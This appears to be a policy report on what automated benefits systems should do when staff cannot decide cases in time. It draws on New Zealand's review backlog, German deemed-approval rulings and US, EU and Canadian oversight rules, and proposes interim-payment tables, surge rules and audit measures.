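| Monitoring | What to measure, and who must act on it | Four measures, reported to a named manager |

The forecast of about 443 cases a day starts from the 332,000 clients in the Ministry of Social Development (MSD)'s *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), which officials prepared for ministers. It assumes that every client answers, that the answers are spread over 250 working days, and that a third need staff, as MSD expected. The capacity of 550 is invented.

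The policy should list a missing reply as a trigger for abstention. Software that treats silence as an answer, as Michigan's did, never abstains in those cases, so the rest of the policy never applies to them. Interim treatment can differ by trigger. For example, a new bank account the day before payday may justify a one-day hold, but a reported rent increase does not.

The decision-maker needs real power over the case. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to overseeing benefits software, describes human oversight as the power to intervene, including by changing or suspending the system. One test is whether the person who answers the phone can release a payment that day. Abdulkarim Adam, the laid-off bus driver in California, called every day without reaching anyone who could do this.

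Capacity should include minutes per case, because an office can always finish more cases by reading them less carefully. The forecast also needs a threshold at which managers must accept that it is wrong. If a third of clients have changes to report, then 33 of the first 100 responses should report one, give or take 5. Finding 80 would have shown almost immediately that the forecast was wrong, unless the first people to reply were very unusual.

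MSD's officials had little information to forecast from. The panel that checked the impact statement wanted data on how many staff it would take to collect the information manually and how much work automation would save. It also thought consulting the system's future users would have been useful, but accepted that there was no time.

A surge rule should take effect without a meeting. It should also account for the possibility that many cases will arrive together for the same reason, as Waymo's requests for help did during the blackout.

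A Ministry of Social Development (MSD) standard required a person to reconsider any automated decision a client challenged. Work and Income's *Review of decision for Mandatory Reviews* says that a client who disagrees with an automatic decision to continue a benefit can have MSD look at it again, and can then apply for a formal review. The abstention policy should specify what the client receives during both stages.

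Before launch, an agency should confirm that it has the power to correct harm. MSD has no legal power to compensate people for wrongful suspensions, but it was already asking Parliament to amend the Social Security Act to create the checks, so it could have asked for that power in the same bill.

### New Zealand's table with the missing row

This version adds a row missing from MSD's original table, for clients who answered on time but whose answers nobody has read. If an answer is on file, read or unread, the software cannot stop payment.

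| What the client does | Payment in the meantime | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that nothing has changed | Continues | Software resets the review date |
| Reports a change on time | Continues at the old rate | Staff decide within 20 working days. After that, software starts any claimed increase provisionally and alerts a senior officer |
| Answers incompletely | Continues at the old rate | Staff ask for what is missing and allow another 20 working days |
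| Asks for more time | Continues | Staff extend the date or exempt the client |
| Does not answer | Continues until staff have checked | Staff confirm that the notice arrived, look for unread mail, try another way to reach the client, then suspend |
| Cannot take part because MSD's systems or staff are unavailable | Continues | MSD moves the date for everyone affected |

The impact statement proposed an exception for a major system outage that prevented either MSD or its clients from meeting the requirements. The last row extends that exception to staff shortages, which would probably need a change in the law.

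**If deferrals run at 2.4 times the forecast**, staff receive about 1,060 cases a day instead of 443 and finish 550. After 11 working days the backlog exceeds ten days' work, and MSD sends fewer notices. But clients who already have notices keep replying. If they take ten working days on average to reply, the backlog roughly doubles to 10,700 cases before it levels off. That is more than 19 days' work, just within the deadline.

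No client who answered loses a payment. But to stop the backlog growing, MSD must cut new notices by almost half, and a full round of checks would then take nearly two years. The Act requires a full round every 52 weeks, so the surge rule needs a legal exception too. Alternatively, software could approve simple changes, such as a rent rise with a tenancy agreement attached. If it settled half the reported changes, staff could handle the rest.

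**A failed notification system.** If email alerts fail, as MSD's did, a client's silence doesn't count against them, because under the repaired table MSD must show that the notice arrived. German health insurers face a similar rule. They get extra time to decide a claim if they seek an expert opinion and tell the patient. In BSG (2022), the Federal Social Court (Bundessozialgericht, or BSG) held that the extra time applies only if the insurer's letter reached the patient, and that the insurer must prove it did.

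MSD could compare the number of letters with the number of alerts each day, and move the review date for everyone whose alert was missing. But checking on people who don't answer takes staff time. If a tenth of clients don't answer, staff must make about 130 checks a day. If each check takes as long as a review, the checks take up nearly a quarter of staff capacity, so the forecast has to include them.

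If no reviewers work for a week, about 2,200 cases accumulate at the forecast rate. Staff can handle 107 extra cases a day, so they need about 21 working days to catch up. Meanwhile, software continues the payments, and no one loses payments for failing to reply, because no one is there to do the checks. The senior officer may also be absent, so a policy that relied only on escalation would fail this test. A client whose rent has risen still has too little money until the provisional increase begins, which is a reason to keep the deadline for starting it short.

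### Five rules for a missed deadline

Suppose an agency has failed to decide 1,000 cases by its deadline, and 80% of the people are entitled to payment. Staff reach the cases four weeks later. Each week in the table is one week for one person.

| Rule at the deadline | Weeks of wrongful stop | Weeks of wrongful grant |
|---|---|---|
| Stop payment | 3,200 | 0 |
| Continue an existing payment | 0 | 800 |
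| Grant a new payment provisionally | 0 | 800, repayable |
| Stop payment, but escalate to someone who decides within a week | 800 | 0 |
| Treat the claim as approved until next year's check | 0 | 10,400 |

Escalation works better when combined with continued payment. If senior staff can decide every case within a week, the combination produces 200 weeks of wrongful grants and no wrongful stops. But in a surge, senior staff may have no more time than anyone else.

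Continuing payment doesn't help new applicants, who have no payment to continue. A provisional grant helps them but may leave them with a debt they can't repay. The agency can most easily justify stopping payment when it has tried more than once to reach the recipient and has proof that she received its notice.

*Deemed approval*, in the last row, treats an application as approved when the agency misses its deadline. This gives the agency the strongest reason to be on time, but it is expensive if the approval is final, because 200 ineligible people keep the payment for a year.

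### How Germany narrowed deemed approval

Section 13(3a) of Germany's Social Code Book V took effect in February 2013. As it stood in 2020, it gave a statutory health insurer three weeks to decide on a request for treatment, or five if it sought an expert opinion. An insurer that couldn't meet the deadline had to tell the patient in good time, in writing and with reasons. If it gave no sufficient reason, the treatment counted as approved when the deadline passed. A patient who then bought necessary treatment could claim the money back.

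From 2016 the Federal Social Court read this generously, holding that patients could demand the treatment itself. It abandoned that reading in BSG (2020), decided on 26 May. The case concerned a man with a shrunken cerebellum who had trouble walking. On 24 February 2016 his neurologist asked the insurer for Fampyra, a medicine licensed only for walking problems in multiple sclerosis. A trial on a private prescription had clearly helped the patient. The insurer sought an expert opinion, which gave it until 30 March to decide. It refused on 17 May, almost seven weeks late, and a lower court ordered it to supply the medicine because it had missed the deadline.

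The Federal Social Court ruled that when an insurer misses the deadline, patients are entitled only to buy the treatment and claim the cost. The insurer must pay even for treatment that the scheme would not normally cover, unless the patient knew it wasn't covered or was grossly negligent in not knowing. Even a refusal supported by a medical report doesn't by itself put the patient in bad faith. The insurer must still decide the original request, and the right to buy at its expense ends once that decision is binding. A patient who takes a continuing medicine must be in good faith at each purchase.

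The court sent the case back for a decision on whether the man was entitled to the medicine under the ordinary rules.

This version of deemed approval helps people with savings much more than people without. The BSG acknowledged that some patients could not afford to buy first, but held that lawmakers had accepted this and that equal treatment didn't require more. LSG München's *Krankenversicherung* (2021), a Bavarian appeal ruling on art therapy, reached the same conclusion about the constitution. BSG (2021) is slightly more generous because it also mentions freeing the patient from the cost, which could help if a supplier will wait for payment.

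Suppose the 1,000 people in the table are waiting for a continuing treatment, and half of them can pay for it in advance. The German rule would leave 400 entitled people without treatment for four weeks, a total of 1,600 weeks of wrongful stops. The rule would not work for cash benefits, because people cannot buy an income and then claim reimbursement. The closest equivalent for cash benefits is provisional payment.

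The courts also ruled against attempts by patients and insurers to exploit the deadline. In October 2020 another ruling, BSG (2020), denied reimbursement to patients who had committed to buying the treatment before the deadline passed. LSG München's *Genehmigungsfiktion bei "vorläufiger" Leistungsablehnung allein zur Fristwahrung* (2020) concerned an insurer that refused a request because documents were missing and promised to decide again later. The court held that the refusal was unlawful and did not prevent deemed approval. Any agency with a strict deadline may be tempted to do the same, so its policy should forbid refusals whose only purpose is to meet the deadline.

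### What official rules require

Rules on government software in the United States, the European Union and Canada all require some kind of human involvement or fallback, but none of the provisions below specifies what a person should live on in the meantime.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules on high-impact AI | A fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm, where practicable, and timely human review where appropriate | Interim treatment, and how soon is "timely" |
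| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | People who can override the system or halt it in a safe state | What a safe state means for the person waiting |
| Canada's directive | An impact assessment, notice and recourse, with further duties at higher impact levels | Interim treatment when staff fall behind |

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued the American rules in April 2025 and gave federal agencies a year to comply. The rules presume that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions on benefits, and they recognise that software can cause harm by silently declining to act. An agency that can't comply must safely stop using the AI, but its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work.

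Those rules exclude software that follows only rules written by people, such as "No answer by the review date, so stop payment." A federal agency could therefore copy New Zealand's automatic stop without having to provide the fail-safe. The preamble to the EU's Act treats simple rule-based software similarly, but Canada's directive covers it.

The EU's AI Act classifies software for deciding on essential public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits and watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for this kind of system from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new date covers sections 1 to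 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. The delay was meant to allow time to prepare the necessary standards and support, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

Cooley also gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that was the final deadline for systems already in use, so an authority buying a new system would be unwise to rely on it.

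The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish an impact assessment before they put a system into production, and to update it when the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists recourse among the directive's purposes. According to Osler's *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department may also need contingency plans and backups in case the system becomes unavailable, depending on the impact level. Such plans would not have prevented New Zealand's backlog, because the software kept running while the staff fell behind.

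The version of MSD's own standard in the impact statement required automated decisions to match the intended policy and not to deny clients their correct entitlement. The winter payments stopped anyway, because the standard contained no test that would have revealed the conflict. *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard* describes a version updated in 2026, which a new automated process must satisfy before launch. Running the three events above through a draft design would be one way to check that it complies.

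Martin and colleagues argue that scrutiny should increase with the software's autonomy. Software that can stop someone's income needs all ten entries, while a tool that makes scanned letters readable probably needs none. Unnecessary safeguards can also do harm. If everyone could opt out of software that merely checks forms for blank answers, agencies would have to maintain two processes, and all claimants might wait longer.

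### What to measure

The age of the oldest undecided case shows delays that are not always reflected in the average completion time. If staff finish 95 easy cases in two days each and leave five untouched for 60 days, the average is two days because it only counts completed cases. A manager who checks the oldest undecided case will see that it has waited 60 days and can find out why.

The second measure is the number of people without service while they wait. An agency can avoid a file-by-file count like MSD's by recording when each client's answer arrived, when staff decided on it and whether payment was on. Under the repaired table, no client's payment should be stopped while staff have yet to decide on the answer, so a single case is a reason to investigate.

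Agencies should also count reversals by group, with both decisions and appeals in view. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who appeal | 100 | 20 |
| Refusals reversed | 50 | 15 |
| Reversals per appeal | 50% | 75% |
| Reversals per refusal | 5% | 1.5% |

Group B looks worse off by one percentage and better off by the other. Its members may have fewer good cases or find it harder to appeal. The agency can tell which only by re-examining a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

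Random audits do the same for cases that software decided alone, and so deal with selective feedback. Martin and colleagues call this a "human alongside the loop", and add that it keeps staff in practice at the task. Small samples can be informative. If auditors check 300 random cases and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because at 1% the chance of such a clean sample would be

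$$0.99^{300}\approx 5\%.$$

The audit should include people whose payments stopped because they didn't answer. Otherwise it will miss those whom the default harmed most.

### The cost of continuing to pay

Some clients who are no longer eligible would probably report a trivial change to keep being paid until staff reach the form. The impact statement gives an idea of how much this might cost in New Zealand. It estimated that reviewing an extra 225,000 clients would save about NZ$238 million over five years, or about $4 per client per week. Even if all the savings came from the third of clients whom MSD expected to report changes, the average would be $12 a week for each of them.

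On that assumption, paying the old rate for four more weeks costs about $49 per client who reports a change. Arrears averaged $140 for people who lost supplementary payments in the backlog. The comparison is rough, because the savings build up over time and a few clients will have large overpayments. Staff can limit these overpayments by first opening the answers that suggest a big reduction. A client who reports higher earnings could also choose the lower rate at once to avoid a debt.

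Recovering the money later is harder, as Justice Brennan accepted in *Goldberg*. Germany's good-faith test suggests a reasonable limit, under which an agency would pursue only people who knew, or obviously should have known, that they weren't entitled to the money.

The time limit should apply to the agency's decision, not to continued payment. A limit on payment would cut off the same people as before if the agency is late. Payment could still end before the decision if the client ignores a further request that the agency can show she received.

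Better staffing would also shorten the period of overpayment. The impact statement put staff costs at about $7.6 million. If they rose to 2.4 times that figure, in line with the number of cases, MSD would need roughly another $10.6 million. That is 4% of the expected savings, or 22% if MSD had to spend it in each of the five years.

### Reviewers who approve without thinking

People often defer to software even when they have reason to doubt it. Allegheny County's screeners, for example, gave only somewhat less weight to high-risk labels that were mistaken. Reviewers working without software also make many errors, as American food assistance denials show. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research doesn't establish which kinds of oversight suit benefits or what training reviewers need, so an agency has to test its own oversight and training.

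An abstention policy could start with the time reviewers have available. Ten reviewers with six productive hours each have 3,600 minutes a day, enough for 300 cases at 12 minutes each. If 720 cases arrive each day instead, a manager can clear the backlog by cutting the time per case to five minutes. The official capacity would then look excellent, and people might not notice the change in quality. Writing a minimum time per case into the policy makes that shortcut visible.

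An agency can also add copies of old cases with known answers to the queue, some with a wrong recommendation from the software. If reviewers overturn 12 of 20 wrong recommendations, they catch 60% of such errors. They may catch more if they record their own view before seeing the software's recommendation, as the Swedish radiologists did before switching on the marks.

When payment continues during review, a careless approval does an eligible client no harm, but a careless refusal cuts off her payments. An agency that can assign a second reader to only some decisions should therefore use one for proposals to stop or refuse payment, and keep paying existing clients until both readers agree.
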